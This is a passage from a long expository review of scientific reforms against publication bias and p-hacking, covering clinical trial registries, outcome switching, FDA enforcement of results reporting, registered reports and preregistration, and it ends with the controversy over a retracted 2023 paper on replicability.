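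### Fewer successful trials after 2000

If registration stops researchers from choosing their outcome after seeing the data, fewer trials should report success. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this drop in 55 trials supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) between 1970 and 2012. Each tested a drug or dietary supplement for cardiovascular disease and cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. None of the earlier trials had registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

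The most suggestive evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the declared primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, they could have claimed success in about half of the trials, not far from the earlier 57%.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall, and a before-and-after comparison cannot establish it. No trials were registered before 2000 and all were registered after it, so anything else that changed around that year could have produced the same result. They rule out a few alternatives. For example, the later drugs were not compared with other drugs more often, since trials in both periods used a placebo about equally often (60% and 64%). Other explanations remain possible. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, leaving new treatments less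 room to help. The NHLBI also had a direct role in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

The primary outcomes also changed. Roughly 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a stand-in for health, such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which a drug can often change more easily than it can prevent a death. Only about 4 of the 25 later trials did. This can't fully explain why fewer trials showed a benefit, because among those that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the number showing a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

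The timing of registration is a bigger reason to doubt how much credit the registry deserves. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created ClinicalTrials.gov. Many of these trials had probably started recruiting before they could register, so something else must have kept them to their plans in the early years, perhaps the written protocol or the NHLBI's supervision. Very large trials often find no benefit in any case. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 of them, and 33 (28%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome.

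Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same years would be a better test, but it could also be biased, because careful researchers may be more likely to register. The fall from 57% to 8% is too large to be chance and fits the expected effect of registration, but nobody knows how much of it registration caused.

### When the reported outcome is not the registered one

Registration restrains researchers only if they report the outcomes they registered or explain any changes. Doing neither is called outcome switching. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, looked for it in all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They took the outcomes planned before each trial began from its protocol if a suitable one was public, and otherwise from its registry entry. Two researchers compared these outcomes with the published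 article, and a senior colleague repeated the work.

Goldacre and colleagues followed CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials that all five journals appeared to endorse. CONSORT allows researchers to change an outcome if they say so and give reasons, and Goldacre and colleagues counted any declared change as correct reporting. Whenever they found an undeclared discrepancy, they wrote a letter to the journal for publication.

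| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 5.4 | 58 | 23 |

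The 58 letters mean that 87% of the trials broke the guidelines, but fewer misled readers, because a trial that left out one minor secondary outcome got a letter just like one that swapped its primary outcome. More worryingly, 13 trials (19%) failed to report at least one planned primary outcome anywhere. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review of 27 similar studies, which found a discrepancy in the primary outcome in a median of 31% of trials. Where researchers could assess the effect, the switch favoured significant results about half the time.

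The journals handled the letters differently. The *BMJ* published them as online comments and formally corrected one trial. *The Lancet* printed most of its letters, usually with replies from the researchers, but took an average of 150 days. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter. Editors at *Annals* published the letters but objected to the project, writing that specifying outcomes in advance was "not an altar at which to worship".

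Some editors reasonably objected that registry entries can be vague or out of date and that a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor one, but neither problem justifies leaving a change undeclared. Editors at two journals also said that they lacked space to print every planned outcome, yet the articles included an average of more than five new ones. The *New England Journal of Medicine* thought that interested readers could compare the article with the registry and the protocol. Its readers were better placed than most to do this, since 19 of its 22 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. But each comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours, and few doctors will spend that long checking one article.

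A journal could do this checking itself. At four hours a trial, checking the 22 trials that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in those six weeks would have taken one person about 15 hours a week. Mistakes would be rare if the checkers were as careful as Goldacre and colleagues, who know of two errors among the 756 discrepancies they recorded. The editors' view of whose job it was seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the workload. *JAMA*'s editors told the team that inaccurate registry entries were more of an issue for the people overseeing the registries. Yet the editors of four of the five journals had signed the 2004 statement that made registration a condition of publication.

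### Missing results and missing fines

Checking whether a trial has posted its results on time is much easier than comparing outcomes, because a computer can do it. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the registry at least 15 times a month and wrote software to pick out the trials whose results were due under the law. By 16 September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Researchers had submitted results for 63.8% of them, and for 40.9% by the legal deadline. The share reporting on time had not improved since July 2018.

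According to Fierce Biotech's *More than half clinical trials still hidden from public view*, companies reported 50% of their trials on time, compared with 34% for universities and other non-industry sponsors and 31% for the US government. Sponsors with many trials reported on time far more often than those with few, so part of the problem may be that small teams lack staff who know the rules. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. They may have been hiding bad results, or some may have gone out of business.

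A trial without results in the registry may have reported them in a journal article. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covered 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017. Of these, 46% had results in the registry, but 81% had reported results somewhere within five years. About a decade after the journals' rule took effect, 64% had registered before they began. US law covers only some trials. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 overdue trials without results in October 2020 and counted four as covered by US law. The number covered was probably higher, because a court ruling that year extended the law to older trials.

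DeVito and colleagues suggested that compliance was poor because regulators did not enforce the law. The FDA could have fined sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each trial. Fines on all 1,523 trials that were unreported in September 2019 would have come to over $15 million a day. Goldacre told Fierce Biotech that, to his knowledge, the agency had never issued a fine.

The FDA has since become more active, and on 30 March 2026 it sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. In April the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. This is lower than the 36.2% that DeVito and colleagues found in 2019, but the two figures may not cover comparable trials. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*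 that the agency did not disclose which period it had examined or its mix of drug and device trials. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time, blamed companies for "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results", although the 2019 figures suggest that the government's own trials also had missing results.

Besides a reminder, its mildest step, the agency can send a Pre-Notice of Noncompliance, which asks for a voluntary correction, and then a formal notice, which gives the recipient 30 days before fines become possible. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 Pre-Notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of notices and penalties also listed eight formal notices, and it listed no fines. The agency sent two more letters in October, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, *FDA issues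 noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, 2026). European regulators have also begun to enforce their disclosure rules (GMJ News, *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules*, 2026).

Formal notices seem to get attention. The FDA's page lists a response letter in six of the eight cases, about four to ten months after the notice. A few hundred notices a year might therefore achieve a good deal without any fines, but the agency has averaged fewer than two a year since 2021.

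The public registry let outsiders find both problems. Goldacre and colleagues could see that an outcome had changed because the original was on record, and DeVito and colleagues could list overdue trials by sponsor. Oxford still runs a public tracker, the Bennett Institute's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, according to which the FDA does not publicly track compliance. But the Oxford researchers could not correct articles or fine sponsors. Editors and regulators could, but mostly chose not to, and a sponsor who expects that has little reason to fear being caught.

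Sponsors behave differently when the regulator asks for a particular study. When the FDA approves a drug, it may require further studies or agree on them with the company. According to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026), companies completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and published the vast majority of the results. The comparison is loose because the figure includes results published outside the registry. Still, the FDA knows exactly which study it is waiting for, and the company probably has other business before the agency that it doesn't want to put at risk.

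## Registered reports: acceptance before results

Trial registries left journals free to choose which trials to publish after seeing the results. A team could register its plan, follow it exactly and still struggle to publish because the drug had not worked. With a registered report, the journal decides whether to publish a study before it begins. The neuroscience journal *Cortex* introduced the modern version in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, most of them in neuroscience and the social and behavioural sciences.

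### From plan to publication

Authors write the article up to the end of the methods before they collect any data. Under *Registered Reports Guidelines*, a set of instructions that any journal may adopt, they also confirm that they have the necessary support in place. The study then goes through six steps, each guarding against a different problem.

| Step | What happens | What it guards against |
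|---|---|---|
| First submission | Authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan | HARKing, because the journal has the hypotheses before any data exist |
| First-stage review | Referees judge the question and the methods, and can ask for changes | Weak designs, such as samples that are too small |
| Acceptance in principle | The journal promises to publish the article whatever the result | Publication bias, and much of the motive for p-hacking |
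| Data collection and analysis | Authors register the accepted plan and carry it out | P-hacking, because the plan fixes the main analysis |
| Second-stage review | Referees check that the authors followed the plan and drew sound conclusions | Undeclared deviations, overstated conclusions, and referees who dislike the result |
| Publication | The journal prints the complete article | Null results that never appear |

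Suppose the team testing the blood pressure drug submits a plan for 60 patients. A referee calculates that, if blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15 points, the trial would have less than a one in five chance of detecting a four-point drop. The team raises the number to 450, which gives about 80% power, and the journal accepts the plan. The trial then finds a drop of one point (p = 0.48). In the second-stage review, a referee cannot object that the dose was too low, because the journal has already approved it. The team may add that the drug seemed to help patients over 70 if the article labels this analysis as exploratory.

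According to the guide *Practical routes to preregistration*, authors may make only minor changes to an accepted plan, and only with the editor's approval. The journal can still reject the finished article if the authors departed from the plan or drew conclusions the data do not support. Authors can also break the arrangement by withdrawing a study that gave a disappointing result. Some journals log withdrawn studies so readers know of them, but nobody can force a team to finish its article.

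### A parapsychology journal tries it first

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal suggested in 1966 that journals should judge research by its procedures alone. In 1974 Martin Johnson, a professor of parapsychology (the study of psychic powers) at the University of Utrecht, proposed that researchers should write everything except the results and then wait until an editor had promised to publish the study "regardless of the outcome of the experiment". The next year he and his colleague Sybo Schouten founded the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which became the first journal to act on the idea. From 1976 its editors asked authors to submit their designs before running their studies, and gave priority to those who did.

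The journal published both registered reports and ordinary articles for about 17 years, so Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) could compare them in *Registered reports*. Two of the three coded the experiments without knowing which articles the journal had accepted in advance. They found statistically significant support for 8.4% of the 131 hypotheses in the registered reports, compared with 28.4% of the 232 in the ordinary articles.

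This comparison is unusually informative because, if psychic powers do not exist, about 5% of the tests should be significant by chance. The registered reports came close to that (the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.0% to 16.8%), while the ordinary articles had almost six times that rate. Differences in topic or date did not explain the gap. But researchers had chosen which route to take, and those who submitted designs early may have run better experiments. Wiseman and colleagues also could not check whether researchers had followed their plans, because the journal had apparently not kept them. They call their evidence circumstantial.

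The journal printed its last registered report in 1992–93, and mainstream psychologists had taken little notice of the format. Chris Chambers proposed it again in 2012 after *Cortex* invited him to join its editorial board. *Perspectives on Psychological Science* and *Social Psychology* adopted it at about the same time. The medical journal *The Lancet* also reviewed trial protocols in advance, but it never promised to publish the results, and it stopped in 2015.

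### Many journals, few articles, missing plans

Hardwicke and Ioannidis, in *Mapping the Universe of Registered Reports*, counted 91 journals that had adopted the format by February 2018 and 91 finished articles published in them. By about 2021 more than 300 journals had adopted it, but only 94 had published any registered reports, 591 in total, so most adopting journals had committed themselves to very little. The format can be very rare outside psychology. A search of the sport and exercise science literature in late 2024 found ten registered reports that tested a hypothesis. In 2025 Syed and Frankenhuis, in *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*, were still arguing for the format in research on how mental disorders develop.

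Hardwicke and Ioannidis also found that some journals did not make the accepted plans available and that there was no central registry. Without the plan, a reader has to trust that the referees noticed every deviation, and registration should make that trust unnecessary. Plans were unavailable because *Cortex* had not required authors to publish them, and later journals copied its rules. Only half of the 70 journals that had permanently adopted the format by 2018 had such a requirement. After the Center for Open Science and *Cortex* changed their model rules, the share rose to 87% of 213 journals by about 2021. That figure covers only journals' policies, and nobody seems to have checked how well journals enforce them.

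Registered reports can be hard to identify. Obels and colleagues, whose study appears below, took 72 psychology articles from the Center for Open Science's list of registered reports and found that ten were not registered reports. In a Cardiff University doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) describes journals that failed to label their registered reports or labelled ordinary articles as registered reports.

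A plan that readers can find may still be too vague to check. O'Mahony cites a study of registered reports in which many hypotheses were so unclear that readers could not tell how the authors had tested them. A strict second-stage review helps little in such cases, because almost any analysis fits the plan. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes a study of research using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. Only 15 of 92 published articles with a registered plan had followed it in full. The 92 included both registered reports and studies with unreviewed plans, and *Null and Noteworthy* does not give separate figures, so it is unclear how much better the reviewed ones did.

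### 44% against 96%

The best-known evidence on the format comes from *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021), which compared the 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology articles that tested a hypothesis. For each article, the researchers coded whether the results supported the first hypothesis, in full or in part. Among the ordinary articles, 96% reported support, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

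The 96% is the more suspicious of the two figures. Like the 89.6% of claims that were significant in SCORE's papers, it is too high for studies with 80% power. Counting partial support as success makes it a little more plausible, but psychologists would still need hypotheses that are almost always right and studies that almost never miss a real effect. Selective publication explains the figure more easily. If ordinary studies succeeded 44% of the time and nobody p-hacked, a positive result would have to be about 30 times as likely to be published as a null one for 96% of published results to be positive. With p-hacking, less selection would be needed.

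The 44% is harder to interpret, since registered reports may differ from ordinary articles in ways that have nothing to do with bias.

Riskier hypotheses could account for much of the gap in success rates between registered reports and other papers. Researchers who know that the journal will publish a null result are freer to test ideas that will probably fail, and some may even choose the format because they expect a null result. But this wouldn't make 96% a credible success rate for the other papers. Riskier hypotheses also probably don't explain the gap in the parapsychology comparison, because all the hypotheses there concerned psychic powers and were presumably about equally unlikely.

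Nosek and Lakens's 2014 article *Registered Reports* introduced the format in *Social Psychology* as a partial solution to the lack of incentives for replication. Many early registered reports were replications, including about half of those that Obels and colleagues examined. If half of the 71 were replications and succeeded at the 36% rate of the 2015 psychology project, they would account for 13 of the 31 positive results. The other 18 would come from 35 new studies, a success rate of 51%. Replications would therefore explain only a small part of the difference.

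Researchers who choose registered reports may have been less inclined to p-hack in the first place. If so, their habits explain the low rate of positive results, and they would have reported plenty of null results in ordinary articles too, at least where journals let them. Comparing the same researchers' registered reports and ordinary articles would test this.

Scheel and colleagues drew their ordinary articles from across psychology without matching them to the registered reports, so differences in journal or topic could explain why the registered reports had a lower share of supported hypotheses. Errington and colleagues, in their account of the cancer project, mistakenly describe the two groups as coming from the same journals. O'Mahony paired each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary articles from the same journal and period, as close as possible in topic, design and population.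 She also counted every hypothesis instead of only the first. The registered reports again had a lower share of supported hypotheses. Matching makes journals and topics an unlikely explanation, but it does not control for the authors' caution or their choice of hypotheses.

A newer comparison suggests that the size of the gap varies by field. Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, itself a registered report, matched the ten registered reports from sport and exercise science with 59 ordinary articles from the same journals and years. Results supported the first hypothesis in 70% of the registered reports and 86% of the ordinary articles. They describe this difference as marginally significant (p = 0.095), though a two-sided test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.19. Across all hypotheses the rates were 54%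 and 79%, a clearly significant difference, but the 41 hypotheses in the registered reports came from only ten articles, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

There is strong evidence that registered reports contain many more null results than standard papers, so readers see findings that would otherwise have gone unpublished. It is unknown how much of the gap comes from less p-hacking rather than from different authors testing different ideas.

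### Better studies, or better disguised preferences

Null results are useful only if the studies behind them are sound, because a badly run experiment can also find no effect. Soderberg and colleagues (2021) tested the quality of registered reports by asking 353 researchers to review 29 of them and 57 ordinary articles in psychology and neuroscience. They paired the articles by topic, and half of the pairs also shared a lead author or a journal. The raters scored each article on 19 criteria, eight of them before seeing the results. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, the registered reports scored much higher for rigour and overall quality. Ratings for novelty and creativity did not differ, and the ordinary articles did not score higher on any criterion.

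The ratings were meant to be blind, but O'Mahony notes that most raters guessed the format correctly. Raters who admired the format could therefore have scored its articles higher, perhaps without noticing. But the advantage persisted among raters who described themselves as sceptical or neutral about registered reports, so enthusiasm probably does not explain all of it. The equal scores for novelty also count against the fear that prior review would favour dull research, though 29 articles is a small sample.

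Obels, Lakens and colleagues (2020) used a less subjective check in *Analysis of Open Data and Computational Reproducibility in Registered Reports in Psychology*. They tried to rerun the main analyses of 62 registered reports without contacting the reports' authors.

| Stage | Articles |
|---|---|
| Registered reports in the sample | 62 |
| Data and analysis code both available | 36 |
| Code ran | 31 |
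| Main results came out as published | 21 |

Researchers could reproduce the results of 58% of the registered reports that had shared data and code, or 34% of all 62. The most common obstacles were missing code for some of the published values and code that stopped with an error. About 60% of the registered reports supplied analysis code, compared with about 10% of the articles in an earlier study of the journal *Cognition*, which covered articles from after the journal made data sharing compulsory. Other researchers had reproduced the results of 11 of 35 articles from that journal without the authors' help.

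The 58% figure is low compared with SCORE, whose analysts precisely reproduced 77% of the papers for which they had data and code. The two figures are not quite comparable, because SCORE tested selected claims while Obels and colleagues tried to reproduce every main result in an article. The judgements by Obels and colleagues were also uncertain, since the two people coding each article at first agreed on whether the results had reproduced in only about 55% of cases. They settled on a definition after discussing their disagreements. Still, first-stage referees review an analysis plan before the data exist, so they can easily miss an error in the final code, and acceptance in advance does nothing to catch it unless the second-stage referees run the code.

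### Do the findings replicate more often?

Nobody seems to have repeated a set of findings from registered reports alongside similar findings from ordinary articles to compare directly how well they replicate. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review of research on the format, was presented at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science in June 2026. Its abstract calls the evidence limited. It lists better reporting of null results, more transparency and higher study quality as potential benefits, and does not mention replication.

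The arithmetic in the first section suggests what such a test might find. Suppose that registered reports have no p-hacking or publication bias, that 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out positive, and that 44% of all tests do. The share of positive findings that replicate then depends heavily on statistical power.

| | Studies with 80% power | Studies with 50% power |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hypotheses that are true | 52% | 87% |
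| Share of positive findings that are true | 95% | 98% |
| Share of positive findings that a replication of the same size would confirm | 76% | 49% |

In both columns nearly all the positive findings are true, but with 50% power about half of them would fail a replication of the same size. Vu and Faridani make this point when they call better replicability and less publication bias "distinct objectives". They estimate that observational studies replicate more often than randomised trials because the observational studies have larger samples, even though they show stronger evidence of p-hacking.

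Registered reports should improve replication rates mainly where referees insist on large samples. O'Mahony cites a census in which only about 40% of the journals offering the format set a statistical power requirement. More encouragingly, she reports that the registered reports Soderberg examined had a larger median sample size than the ordinary articles.

Randomised trials of the format would settle some of these questions, because authors would no longer choose which format to use. *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (Nosek et al., 2022) sets out a plan for one, but no results seem to have appeared by October 2026. The Center for Open Science is further along in testing a related policy through *The Registered Revisions Project*. When referees of an ordinary manuscript ask for new work, the authors can submit a plan for it, and the editor decides on the plan before the new results exist.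 Each participating journal runs its own randomised trial of the policy, and the Center is still inviting journals to join.

### What prior review costs

The most serious drawback is the delay. First-stage review typically adds several months before a researcher can start, and in the cancer project it took an average of 19 weeks. A professor with several projects can work on something else while waiting, but a postdoctoral researcher on a two-year contract may not have enough time, and some grants require researchers to begin collecting data at once. In clinical research, an ethics committee must also approve the exact protocol. If the journal's referees then ask for a change, the protocol goes back to the committee, which may request further changes.

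Supporters reply that ordinary articles are delayed too, only later. *Editorial Perspective*, an article on mental health research, reports that *Cortex* rejects about 90% of ordinary articles but only 10% of registered reports at the first stage and none at the second. An author whose ordinary article is rejected has to start again at another journal, perhaps several times. The reply is fair, but *Cortex* may not be typical. In the survey by Hardwicke and Ioannidis, 29 journals had received 334 plans and accepted 87 of them by July 2017. Some of the rest were presumably still under review, and others had failed. Early-career researchers have the most to lose from delay but write most registered reports, so the wait evidently does not deter all of them.

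Urgent research cannot wait months for review. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the journal *Royal Society Open Science* recruited nearly 900 scientists to review plans within 24 to 48 hours, and aimed to finish the first round of review in a week. By about 2021, the scheme had produced six completed registered reports. This shows that review can be much faster when referees treat the work as a priority, but few referees would keep up that pace for routine studies.

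The format also suits some research badly. It was designed for studies that test a hypothesis, and a team that is exploring a new dataset or running a follow-up experiment every few days has no fixed plan to submit. The census that O'Mahony cites found that journals do allow exploratory analyses in registered reports, contrary to what critics sometimes say, although some journals want them in a separate section. Authors can report these analyses but may not present them as tests of a hypothesis.

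Referees also do more work, since they review both the plan and the finished article, but they can improve a study far more than usual. A colleague who persuaded a team to change its sample size or main measure might be named as an author, but a referee who does so stays anonymous at most journals. Peer Community In Registered Reports, which began in 2021, spreads the load by separating review from the journals. It reviews plans and finished articles itself, and authors can then publish in any partner journal without another round of review. Results-blind review, another variation, removes the delay by letting authors finish the study first and hide the results from the referees. But the referees can then no longer improve the design, and the authors could already have p-hacked.

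Some editors feared that publishing so many null results would reduce citations to their journals. An early analysis of 70 registered reports found that they received as many citations as comparable articles or slightly more, and O'Mahony also found little difference between the formats. Within each format, however, articles with more positive findings received more citations, so acceptance in advance does not remove the citation disadvantage of null results.

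Funders could remove much of the delay by sharing the review with journals. A grant panel and a journal's first-stage referees ask similar questions about the same study, often months apart. Several journals and funders have tried joint review since 2017, so that a successful team receives funding and acceptance together. *Reforming research funding* (2025) proposes that a plan become eligible for funding once a journal has accepted it. O'Mahony notes that only a few partnerships between journals and funders exist, and that they depend on good communication and can add to everyone's workload. A funder that adopted the 2025 proposal would also let journals' referees decide which studies it could consider, which funders may find harder to accept than the extra work.

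## Preregistration without prior review

A researcher can preregister a study by uploading a plan to a public repository that time-stamps it, such as the Open Science Framework (OSF), which the Center for Open Science runs. Nobody reviews the plan first, as referees would for a registered report, and usually nobody checks it afterwards. Writing the plan may still restrain the researcher, and a reader who compares the public plan with the finished study may catch her if she strayed from it.

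### 193 pairs of studies

Van den Akker and colleagues tested whether registration alone changes what psychologists publish. They gathered papers that had earned a preregistration badge from a journal before 2020, or a $1,000 prize that the Center for Open Science paid to researchers who published a preregistered study. They left out registered reports, so prior review could not explain any difference. For each of the 193 studies in the final sample, they searched a citation database for papers with overlapping reference lists. For comparison, they took the first one from the same year that had collected new quantitative data and did not mention registration.

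They registered five predictions, and the first three failed.

| Measure | Preregistered | Not preregistered | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results that were positive | 69% | 68% | No |
| Average effect size (correlation) | 0.29 | 0.36 | No |
| Tests with a reporting error that changes the conclusion | 0.1% | 0.5% | No |
| Studies with a power analysis | 55% | 23% | Yes |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 | Yes |

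A power analysis calculates how many participants a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect. Many registration forms ask for one, which may be why the preregistered studies had larger samples. Larger samples are a benefit, but registration should also stop researchers from hunting for significant results, and the 69% and 68% figures are no evidence that it did.

The comparison could have missed such an effect, though. Van den Akker and colleagues counted only results that matched a planned hypothesis in the preregistered papers, but nearly every test in the results sections of the others, including minor tests that authors had less reason to push toward significance. This probably lowered the share of positive results in ordinary papers, which is far below the 96% that Scheel and colleagues found for first hypotheses.

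The larger samples in preregistered studies may also have hidden a difference. If the true correlation is 0.2, a study of 116 people will detect it 58% of the time and a study of 216 people 84%. Preregistered studies should therefore find more true effects, which could offset a fall in false positives. Van den Akker and colleagues checked this by adjusting for sample size and still found no difference, but they call the test crude. Their results are also compatible with moderately smaller effect sizes in preregistered studies.

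Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) did find differences when they compared preregistered publications with ten papers drawn at random from each of 90 psychology journals. Among the preregistered results, 64% were positive and the median effect size was 0.16, compared with 79% and 0.36 among the others. Their preregistered group included registered reports, which have fewer positive results for reasons that do not apply to unreviewed plans. But the average effect was about as small in the ordinary preregistered studies (0.22) as in the registered reports (0.18), so prior review does not explain all of the gap. Subject matter might also contribute, because preregistration may be more common in some branches of psychology than in others, and sampling journals at random does not correct for that. Van den Akker and colleagues matched their papers by topic, so their comparison is the better guide to what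 preregistration adds.

Neither team could randomly assign researchers to preregister, so more careful researchers may have been more likely to do it. The evidence so far links preregistration in psychology to larger samples but hasn't shown that it affects p-hacking.

### Registration and analysis plans

Some registrations specify every step of the statistical analysis, and economists call these pre-analysis plans. Brodeur, Cook, Hartley and Heyes (2024) used 15,992 test statistics from economics to examine whether that detail reduces p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result. P-hacking can be detected across many papers because too many results fall just inside the significance threshold. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, by the philosopher Maziarz, reports that Brodeur and colleagues compared randomised field experiments whose registrations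 included a pre-analysis plan with experiments whose registrations did not. They concluded that a sufficiently detailed plan can meaningfully reduce p-hacking, because it limits what researchers can change once they know whether a result is significant.

Vague plans could explain the failed predictions in psychology. If many of the 193 plans were vague, the researchers who wrote them had almost as much freedom as those who did not preregister. In a separate study of 300 papers, van den Akker and colleagues found that psychologists' preregistrations often lacked methodological detail.

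According to Wicherts and colleagues (2016), a complete plan should describe every step from hypothesis to final report, allow only one interpretation of each step, and rule out any step it does not mention. For the blood pressure drug, "we will test whether the drug lowers blood pressure" does none of these. A better plan would specify which reading to use, the week and time of day to take it, which statistical test to run, how to handle data from patients who drop out, and when to discard a measurement as faulty. It would also state that no other analysis counts as a test of the hypothesis.

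Nobody can write a perfect preregistration plan, because researchers cannot register choices they don't know they are making. Van Drimmelen and colleagues (2024) observed researchers running a registered clinical trial in the Netherlands and saw them make some decisions without considering any alternative.

Lakens, a defender of preregistration, argues that it is too early to test whether preregistered studies are less biased, because so many plans are vague and so many researchers depart from them. This is a fair point about what good plans could achieve, and the economics result supports it. But a journal that awards badges will get the plans researchers actually write, so the comparison of 193 pairs is the relevant evidence for that journal.

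### Departures from the plan

Claesen and colleagues (2021) compared 27 early preregistered studies with their plans, and according to Maziarz, only one reported all its deviations. Van den Akker and colleagues found frequent undisclosed deviations in their 300 papers. An earlier study by the same group found that about half of preregistered psychology experiments left out at least one planned hypothesis. Some trial researchers also switch outcomes without disclosing it, although medicine has had registries for longer.

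Leaving preregistered hypotheses out of a paper recreates publication bias on a smaller scale. If a team registers four predictions and reports only the two that worked, every prediction in its paper appears to have succeeded. To detect the omission, a reader has to compare the paper with the plan and work out whether the team tested the missing hypotheses under another name.

Some deviations from a preregistered plan improve a study. Lakens (2024) lists unforeseen events, mistakes in the plan, and data that violate the assumptions of the planned test as reasons to deviate. If the monitors at one hospital in the blood pressure trial turned out to be faulty, and the plan did not mention faulty monitors, following it exactly would mean analysing readings known to be wrong. But excluding those readings would be p-hacking if the team looked for faulty monitors only after a disappointing result,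 and only at the hospitals where the drug had done badly.

Rubin (2025) argues that if researchers may deviate from their plan, registration no longer helps readers judge how severe a test was, meaning how likely it was to expose a false prediction. He has a point, because a plan that researchers can leave whenever they have a good reason does not hold the false positive rate at 5%. The practical answer is to report the registered analysis next to the revised one, as Van den Akker and colleagues did. They had planned to count every hypothesis, but realised afterwards that predictions of no effect would make their comparison unfair, since they had assumed that every test in the ordinary papers predicted an effect. They dropped those predictions, said so, and gave both the revised result (p = 0.96) and the registered one (p = 0.98), which readers who distrust the change can use instead.

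### A paper about rigour, retracted

The best-known claim that preregistration makes findings replicate came from a project whose main paper was later retracted. The project ran for six years in four laboratories, at UC Santa Barbara, UC Berkeley, Stanford and the University of Virginia. Nosek led one laboratory, and Leif Nelson, one of the three psychologists who named p-hacking, led another. Each laboratory ran pilot studies, chose which findings to put forward, and tested each again in a large confirmatory study. The laboratories then replicated their own and one another's findings.

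John Protzko and 16 co-authors published a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 9 November 2023 in which 13 of the 16 confirmatory tests were significant, as were 86% of the replications. According to *The reforms are working*, the Center for Open Science's announcement of the paper, the average effect in independent replications was 97% of the effect in the confirmatory test, against about 50% in earlier projects. Protzko and his co-authors credited "rigour-enhancing practices", by which they meant confirmatory tests, large samples, preregistration and openness about methods.

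Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer's first objection was to the design. They wrote in their original critique, quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), that an observational study could not support the paper's causal claim. All 16 findings had received the same careful treatment, so there was no untreated group to compare them with. The laboratories had also picked which pilot findings to submit, and may have picked strong ones.

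Malte Elson had raised a similar point as a referee before publication. In his signed report, included in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* (2023), he suggested that the authors were better researchers than average and had started with better findings. The authors had tried to rule out the possibility that their 16 findings were easy to predict by asking people to forecast the results. The findings proved no more predictable than those in *Many labs 2*, of which only about half had replicated. Elson was unconvinced, partly because the forecasters had not been told who ran the studies or how rigorous the original work was.

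The second objection concerned preregistration. The paper stated that the authors had preregistered all confirmatory tests, replications and analyses, both for the individual studies and for the project as a whole, and it linked to the project's plan on the OSF. Bak-Coleman and Devezer found that the plan neither mentioned the relationship between rigorous practices and replicability nor defined replicability.

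Twelve days after the paper was published, Jessica (2023), a computer scientist who writes on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, described her own search for its preregistration in *Of course its preregistered just give me a sec*. She found two analysis plans, dated 2018 and 2019. The first described an analysis that was in the paper's appendix, and the second described exploratory analyses that were not in the paper. The files with the main results had appeared about a year after the second plan. Bak-Coleman said that he had emailed the authors a week earlier and that they could not yet say whether a matching plan existed. Spiegeloog, an Amsterdam magazine, searched again in March 2024 and found a plan for analysing the replications, but none for the claim that rigorous practices had caused the high success rate.

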